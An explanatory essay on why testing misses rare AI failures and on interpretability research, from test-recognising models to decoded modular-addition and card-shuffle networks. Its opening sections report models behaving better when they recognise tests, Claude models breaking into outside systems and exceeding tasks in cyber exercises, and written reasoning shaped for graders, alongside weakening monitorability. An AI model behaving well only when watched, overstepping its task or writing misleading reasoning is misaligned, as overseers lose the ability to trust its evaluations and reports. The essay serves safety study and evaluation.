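Testing is very good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses would probably escape notice, yet it would occur about 1,000 times a day in a model used 100 million times a day. Testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a disaster that happens once in a billion uses, they would need about three billion.

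These figures also assume that the tests are independent. If testers write 50 scenarios and reword each one 200 times, they have 10,000 tests. But if the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, those tests provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6%, not 0.03%.

An even more important assumption is that the tests resemble actual use. Users make requests that testers didn't think of. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures, so a fault that random testing would find only once in a billion tries can occur every time after someone learns how to trigger it.

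Models also increasingly work as agents that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. Testers who see no failure in 10,000 single steps cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 steps. At that rate, about a quarter of 1,000-step tasks would include at least one failure. The later steps of a long task may also involve situations that no single-step test covers.

Testers can reduce these problems by collecting more realistic tests, but this is much harder if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

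### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is a clear example. Its system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, covers scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something harmful. The share of runs in which it behaved harmfully fell to 0%, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so the result may not show that its training succeeded.

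Anthropic's researchers then looked at the model's activations and found a representation of being tested. Researchers can suppress such a representation by subtracting its direction from the activations during a run. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this one, misalignment rose to about 8%.

The model therefore scored 0% at least partly because it recognised the tests. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 8% of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 19 out of 20 tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.4%. Running more tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no closer to 8%.

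The 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves with ordinary users, who rarely present it with such temptations. Subtracting a direction can also disturb a model in unintended ways, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of subtracting unrelated directions. The suppression may also have been incomplete, in which case the model might behave even worse if fully convinced that a scenario was real. The intervention still gave evidence that the outputs alone could not, because it changed how the model represented its situation without changing the scenario.

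Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave the models internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It later searched about 481 million and found all four, but no others as serious.

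In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Even this small sample is enough to show that the problem was common in this test, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% for its rate.

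Explaining why newer models behaved better proved harder. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Either cause would produce the same good test results. Improved training should also benefit users, but a model that behaves better only when it notices a test may do no better in real use.

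Developers now combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behaviour. A simulation can contain fewer clues that it is a test, but a more capable model may need fewer to recognise it as one.

### What outside reviewers and written reasoning can add

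A company's safety case rests on many such measurements and on judgments about how far to trust them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" previously, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

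METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also saw examples, absent from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

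The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change during its review. Their agreement with the report offers limited reassurance about later models, because an argument based on limited capabilities weakens as capabilities improve.

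Reviewers and automated monitors can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. This text may reveal a plan that the final answer hides. But it is still output, and the model may compute its answer differently from how the text describes. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it does. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed exposing its models' written reasoning to "grading pressure quite a lot".

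In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of models. The usual monitor is another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, so it has less evidence if the reasoning becomes less informative. Monitors can also read activations, and Anthropic's interpretability team prioritized near-term safety work of this kind the same month.

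### Estimating failure rates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to estimate how often a model fails without waiting for a failure. The difference from testing is easy to see in a single neuron:

```
alarm = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 6)
```

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the alarm goes off only when the sum is more than 4.2 standard deviations above its mean. That happens for about 1.1 in 100,000 inputs. A tester who tried 10,000 random inputs would usually see no alarm, but could calculate the rate from the weights without running any tests.

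*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to do this for a powerful AI. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the weights, use it to improve an estimate of how often the model fails catastrophically, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. The method must never assume that the model, or even a small component of it, behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. This would help against a model that behaves well only in tests, because the estimate would not rely on that behaviour.

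ARC has a method of this kind for simple feedforward networks. It estimates the mean output more efficiently than sampling does, on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because a useful estimate has to account for the structure that training puts into the weights. The distribution of real inputs is also much harder to describe than a bell curve. Winer lists both among the problems ARC still has to solve.

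The general hope is that such an estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling. ARC had also conjectured that it could always do slightly better. With n random samples, the expected squared error is proportional to 1/n, so its sum over n = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some method based on the mechanism always keeps this sum finite.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several problems for which this is possible. It also reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not rule out the weaker claim that these estimates can match sampling, but it shows that knowing the mechanism does not always give a speed advantage of this kind.

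### A physics of training

Simon and colleagues propose another way to get beyond trial and error. Their "learning mechanics" would be a mathematical theory of how training changes a network. They argue that such a theory is possible because researchers know the rule that updates the weights and can record every weight at every step. Building it is difficult because billions of weights affect one another, but the paper presents five lines of evidence that simpler patterns exist.

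First, mathematicians can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. Removing nonlinear functions such as ReLU leaves a deep linear network. The smallest example is y = w2 × w1 × x. Its output is proportional to its input, but doubling both weights quadruples the output, so its training is not linear. For suitable data and starting weights, exact solutions show that such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data before weaker ones. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

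Researchers also study the limit in which a network becomes infinitely wide. Training in this limit is either "lazy" or "rich", depending on how the network's designers scale its output. In lazy training, the network's internal representations hardly change from their random starting point, while in rich training they adapt to the data. The network learns features only in rich training, and this learning is what makes a trained network worth reverse-engineering.

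The third line of evidence consists of regularities that researchers have found by experiment, above all scaling laws. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and for a language model it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Within a family of similar models, loss falls in a predictable way as developers increase computing power, data or model size. If only computing power C limits performance, a simple version of the law is

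```
L(C) = L(1) × C^(-a)
```

With illustrative values of 3.00 for the starting loss and 0.05 for the exponent a, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |

Developers can fit the exponent on the smaller runs and predict the loss of the largest one before paying for it. At this exponent, halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power. But nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent in advance from the data and the design of the network. In that respect scaling laws resemble Kepler's laws, which described planetary orbits accurately before Newton explained them.

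Another regularity concerns sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. Near the bottom of a simple valley with curvature s, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom than it started. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In experiments that use the whole dataset for every step, sharpness typically rises to about this limit and then stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

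The fourth line of evidence is that researchers can work out how some training settings depend on one another. One rule concerns the batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each update. Developers who double it can often double the learning rate, halve the number of steps and get nearly the same training run:

| | Original run | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per step | 256 | 512 |
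| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Steps | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Examples processed | 2,560,000 | 2,560,000 |

Two small steps in nearly the same direction move the weights about as far as one step twice as large. The rule applies to the basic training method, stochastic gradient descent. For methods that adjust the step size for each weight, theory suggests the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large would need twice the learning rate.

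A related technique, μP, scales the settings with the network's width so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same. Developers can then find that rate on a small model and use it on a large one, which replaces some of the most expensive trial and error. The theory assumes very wide networks and does not fully explain why μP works so well at practical sizes.

Finally, different networks often learn similar things. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the representations in language models become more like those in vision models as the language models improve. These similarities give some reason to hope that findings about one network will apply to others, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that how similar the representations appear depends on how researchers compare them.

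### What the laws leave out

These laws mostly describe totals and averages. Suppose a model contains a hidden rule that affects one token in a million and increases the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.000005, far too little to notice in a scaling curve. The rule could still matter a great deal if the affected tokens belonged to a command that deleted a company's files.

Even a perfect prediction of the loss would not identify the mechanism behind it, just as perfect accuracy did not single out one circuit for "exclusive or". Simon and colleagues do not expect their theory to settle such questions alone. They want it to leave out detail, and they describe it as too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from other fields.

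They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They also match learning mechanics to Marr's level of the physical device, interpretability to his level of the algorithm, and psychology to his level of what the system computes. The match is loose because Marr's physical level describes how a finished machine carries out its algorithm, while learning mechanics mainly describes how training builds the machine.

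Their comparison with evolution fits better. Biologists can describe an organ without knowing its history, but evolution helps explain why it has its form. Similarly, a theory of training could explain why a network developed one circuit and not another. Interpretability researchers could also use it to test their assumptions, for example that features correspond to directions in the activations, or that only a few features matter for any one input.

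Sceptics object that theorists have worked for decades and still understand only systems far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that rules for choosing training settings are already useful without a complete theory, and that researchers now have many more phenomena to explain. Some of these phenomena come from interpretability. For example, after researchers found that small networks use waves to do clock-style addition, theorists began to work out why training leads to that method.

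## Small networks that have been decoded in full

Clock-style addition is the best-known task for which people have fully decoded a network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and worked out the networks' algorithm from the weights.

The task, addition modulo p, is to add two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and subtract p if the total is p or more. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 5 + 4 is 2. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which allows 12,769 pairs of numbers. They trained their main network, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and more than 200,000 weights, on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

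### Adding by turning around a circle

If the numbers are equally spaced around a circle, adding b to a means starting at a and turning by b's angle. This needs no separate step to subtract p, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle. The size of one step depends on a whole number k, called the frequency. With w = 2πk/p, the algorithm is:

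```
look up:  cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)
combine:  cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb)
          sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
score c:  cos(w(a+b-c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
```

The equations are standard trigonometric identities. The last quantity is 1 if c is the right answer, since a + b − c is then 0 or p, and it is below 1 for every other c. The network does this for several frequencies, adds up the results and picks the c with the highest total:

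```
score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b - c)/p)
```

With p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, one step is 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257 degrees and 4 at 206. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. These values correspond to 103 degrees, the position of 2, which is (5 + 4) mod 7.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 3 | Total |
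|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.62. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 0.40. At k = 3, consecutive numbers are three-sevenths of a circle apart, so the wrong answers that scored well at k = 1 score badly at k = 3.

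Using several frequencies matters even more when p is large. With p = 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The main network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these were weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

### Evidence from the weights, ablations and training

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. They then used a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. An arbitrary list of 113 numbers needs waves at all 56 possible frequencies, but the network's representation of its inputs had waves of significant size at only six, and its later parts used only five of them.

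The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores are also simple enough that ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce them with an error of less than 0.55% of their size. Each pattern corresponds to a direction in the neurons' activations, and cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance along that direction. The formula for score(c), with a fitted coefficient for each frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

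To check that the network uses these waves, Nanda and colleagues ablated (deleted) parts of its computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss a lot. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the remainder was apparently noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing equally among the 113 answers.

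The training curves provided a further test. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Judging by accuracy alone, the network seems to learn addition suddenly.

Nanda and colleagues tracked two losses that can be computed only once the mechanism is known. Restricted loss measures how well the network does using only the five frequencies, and excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually switching to the wave algorithm even though test performance hardly changed. Test performance jumped between 9,400 and 14,000,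 as the memorised answers disappeared. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, favoured the wave algorithm because it works with smaller weights than memorisation does.

The decoded mechanism explained something that the accuracy curve did not show. It could not be used to make a forecast, because both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

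### The clock and the pizza

The second step of the algorithm requires the network to multiply activations, which attention can do fairly easily. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried taking that ability away. Using p = 59, they trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another whose attention always gave the two inputs equal weight. Both represented the numbers as points on circles and got every sum right. The transformer with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock, while the other used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

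The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 4. The sum 10 + 10 is also 8, and its midpoint is at 10, opposite 4. All pairs that add up to 8 have midpoints on the line through 4 and 10, and every other sum has its own line. To identify the sum, the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. It can do that with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

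This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formula for one circle shows the weakness as an extra factor:

```
Clock:  cos(w(a+b-c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a-b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b-c))
```

On the seven-hour circle with k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite on the circle. Using several circles helps, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

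When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. The ordinary network needed only three circles to get them all right.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Strong attention led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza. The switch between them was fairly sharp, and it happened at stronger attention in wider networks. Some networks may mix the two, using the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. But only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others put them along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, which they left to analyze later.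 A complete account of one network therefore left much unexplained about how networks learn this task.

Later work has found more regularity. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same wave-based algorithm in a network that reads its inputs one at a time. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single abstract algorithm, so the Clock and the Pizza may be the same method at a coarse level of description but differ in finer detail. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why each neuron specialises in a single frequency and finds that its random starting weights determine which one.

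Modular multiplication seemed much messier. Networks learned it, but researchers who looked for waves found every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were looking for the wrong waves. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is replaced by a suitable logarithm. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
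| Remainder after division by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 5 equals 3⁵ and 4 equals 3⁴, so they can be multiplied by adding their exponents modulo 6. The sum is 3, and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, as does 20. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network again shows a few clean frequencies. Its weights were readable only to someone who knew which variables to look for.

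### Rival accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Addition on a clock is an example of a group, a set of operations that can follow one another and can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. Any two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, though their order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles as input and output the equivalent single shuffle.

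Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks generalise the clock algorithm by using matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. A simple one assigns 1 to shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. In the researchers' account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by how well its matrix fits the product.

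Chughtai and colleagues had evidence similar to that for clock addition. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the main network's scores. They recovered the matrices of the combined shuffle almost exactly from the activations. Deleting the more important of the two representations from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except with the simple plus and minus signs. They noticed that most neurons take only a few values, because each neuron has the same value for all the shuffles in a large set, called a coset.

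One of their examples amounts to testing whether the card that starts in slot 5 ends up in slot 1. The first shuffle moves this card to some slot j, and the second must then move whatever is in slot j to slot 1. The neuron adds one number for each shuffle:

| Slot | First shuffle moves card 5 here | Second shuffle moves this slot's card to slot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
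| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when the slots match. If their total is positive, the neuron is active and the card cannot end up in slot 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers negative totals. Together, the neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final slot rule out every wrong shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both numbers left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which combines the functions of the two neurons, lowered the loss. They argued that the matrix account predicts neither the cosets nor this improvement, and that most of the evidence for it fits cosets equally well.

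Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained precisely how the neurons work together. Both explanations missed a small set of points that the matrices move onto one another, as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another. For shuffles of five cards, the usual set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of these points, 25 in all. The neurons' contributions add up to a score that depends only on how the proposed answer differs from the correct one.

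This account implies both earlier observations. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The common representation needs at least five points, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, and the results went in the same direction. Interventions may therefore do little to confirm an explanation, even though they can refute one. Wu and colleagues turned to proofs for stronger confirmation.

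### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove it with less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A good explanation should yield a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

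Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention head and no feedforward layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. For the numbers 10, 25, 39 and 40, the head would put about 77% of its weight on 40, nearly all the rest on 39, and almost none on the others, so the network answers 40.

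The network has about 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, most of which use some part of the explanation to avoid checking every input. One proof relies on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and makes worst-case assumptions about the rest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
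|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Gross and colleagues measured how much of the network each proof leaves unexplained and found that shorter proofs leave less unexplained. They also found suggestive evidence that, among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation give better guarantees.

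However, the shortest proofs guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network really has, mainly because of noise, the small parts of the weights that nobody has explained. Suppose 100 such parts each change a score by up to 0.01. If their effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically below 0.1. A proof that doesn't include how they combine has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues found that such worst cases grow quickly from one component to the next, even when the actual noise is small.

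Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. The proof based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks in that half deviated from the explanation, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. All 100 networks showed the patterns that Chughtai and Stander had reported, so checking for those patterns would not have identified the networks that remained unexplained.

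A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The proof based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of the networks, even though the account is partly correct, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Proofs also helped with a gap in the account of modular addition, which had described the neurons' multiplication only as an approximation. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and others showed that the neurons together approximate an integral by a sum, and used this to calculate a limit on the error.

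### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC, which is trying to calculate failure rates from weights, uses a related standard that does not require proof. For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy from its structure, ideally at least as efficiently as random testing does.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks to try to decode in full. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

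| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC used what it had learned from the trained network to write a perfect version by hand:

```
p = ReLU(x0)             q = ReLU(-x0)
r = ReLU(x1 - p + q)     s = ReLU(p - q - x1)
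score for x0 = r - s     score for x1 = s - r
```

p − q equals x0 whether x0 is positive or negative, so r is any amount by which x1 exceeds x0, and s is any amount by which x0 exceeds x1. If the numbers are 3 and 5, r is 2 and s is 0, so the 3 gets a score of 2 and the 5 gets −2.

In the trained network, some quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes when its two input numbers are almost the same. ARC used this difference alone to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

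ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A coincidence with a chance of one in two counts as one bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 2,048 counts as eleven. For the smallest network, the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between pairs of numbers, and 22 for two near-equalities. Training selects useful weights from all the possible ones, and this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the explanation leaves no more bits of surprise than the selection accounts for. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

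This explanation goes through every region of inputs in which the network behaves linearly. The number of regions grows exponentially as the network processes more numbers. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to keep the work manageable, and its estimate was about as efficient as random testing.

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead. One neuron approximately holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if none is positive), and another holds the amount by which the latest number raises this maximum. Other neurons hold the maximum with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this principle to build a network by hand, which had 22 hidden neurons and was 99% accurate.

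However, ARC could explain only five of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons. Most of the others have many connections that do not correspond to anything in the handmade version. The errors in the approximations also add up. Testing the network on 10,000 random lists would typically estimate its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching such tests by analysing the weights would be a major research breakthrough, and has set this as a challenge.

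Researchers have decoded a network with more than 200,000 weights for modular addition but have not decoded one with 432 weights, partly because the standards differ. Nanda and colleagues identified an algorithm that accounts for nearly all of the modular addition network's behaviour, but did not calculate its error rate from the weights. Modular addition also has an exact symmetry that makes thousands of weights follow a few waves. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. ARC's result still shows that people can know what a network is for, see every weight, explain several neurons and build a better version by hand without being able to account for the original network's accuracy.

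### Turning networks into code

Decoding even these networks took a lot of skilled work. Michaud and colleagues automated it for some simple tasks in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Their method trains a small recurrent network, simplifies it, and checks whether its internal states fall into discrete groups that can be labeled with whole numbers. If they do, the method searches for a short formula that gives the next state and the output, and writes it as Python code. For instance, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to store whether there is a carry, so its code needs one variable with two values.

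The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, then a leading language model, could not solve by writing code directly. The method learned from examples of each task, so it did not depend on programs written by people. But all 62 tasks had short exact solutions, and the method failed on 30.

Another approach is to start with a known algorithm and keep the network close to it. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this for recognising textures such as fabric or stone. They set a network's weights to compute the scattering transform, a standard procedure that measures how strongly ripples of different sizes and directions occur in a picture. They then trained the network, in some runs with a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values.

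The paper proves that, under certain stability conditions, an upper bound on the gap between performance on training images and new ones grows in proportion to how far the weights may move. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training images, so quadrupling them halves it. In experiments on four image datasets, this network was more accurate than three alternatives with very little training data, and its filters still looked like ripples after training. On the dataset that least resembled textures, one alternative overtook it as the training data grew.

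This approach avoids decoding an unfamiliar network, but someone must already know an algorithm that performs much of the task. A small change in the weights could also change the network's method a lot. Zhang and colleagues say only that the trained network roughly retains its original interpretation.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hope to go much further than decoding small networks. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they suggest training networks to learn tasks, having AI turn what the networks learned into ordinary code, and running that code instead, with a formal proof that it meets its specification. A simple program can check the proof even if no human can follow it, so people would not have to understand the code or trust the AI that wrote it.

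This would remove the need for explanations that humans can follow, but the other problems would remain. Extraction works on tasks far simpler than the ones language models perform. If the aim is to prove something about the network itself, unexplained noise weakens the result. If code replaces the network, the noise no longer matters, but the code has to do the job equally well. Somebody must also write a formal specification, which is easy for "return the largest of four numbers" but not for "give sound medical advice". The proposal therefore looks most promising for parts of a system with precise requirements, such as access controls, and much less promising for a general assistant.

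### What carries over to large models

The small networks show that training can produce an exact, compact algorithm that nobody programmed, and that people can recover it from the weights. They don't show whether large models consist mostly of such algorithms. Modular addition has a short general solution, which weight decay favours over memorising, but there is no such solution for the facts that language models memorise.

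Researchers also had advantages they would not have with a language model. Stander and colleagues mention that they could test every possible input, that their network was small, and that mathematicians had studied the task thoroughly. Even so, they found the work difficult and its results surprising. The right mathematics for multiplication already existed, but researchers had to realise that it applied. They have no comparable theory for predicting which variables to expect in a model that writes essays.

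Understanding one network may help researchers understand others, but only up to a point. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea that networks converge on the same solutions. In the strong version, similar training always produces the same features and circuits. In the weak version, networks follow common principles but differ in the details. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on shuffles of five cards from different random starting weights. They rejected the strong version because the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. They suggest that there might still be something like a periodic table of features, with each network using some of them. Their evidence for the weak version was that every network used the matrix algorithm. Later work disputed this, but the account that replaced it also describes a family of related circuits.

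ARC believes that researchers have put too much effort into "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that because language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, fully understanding such a model practically requires being able to understand a small network that does the same. This argument is persuasive if full understanding means accounting for a model's accuracy in detail, but less so for someone with a narrower aim, such as finding one harmful mechanism.

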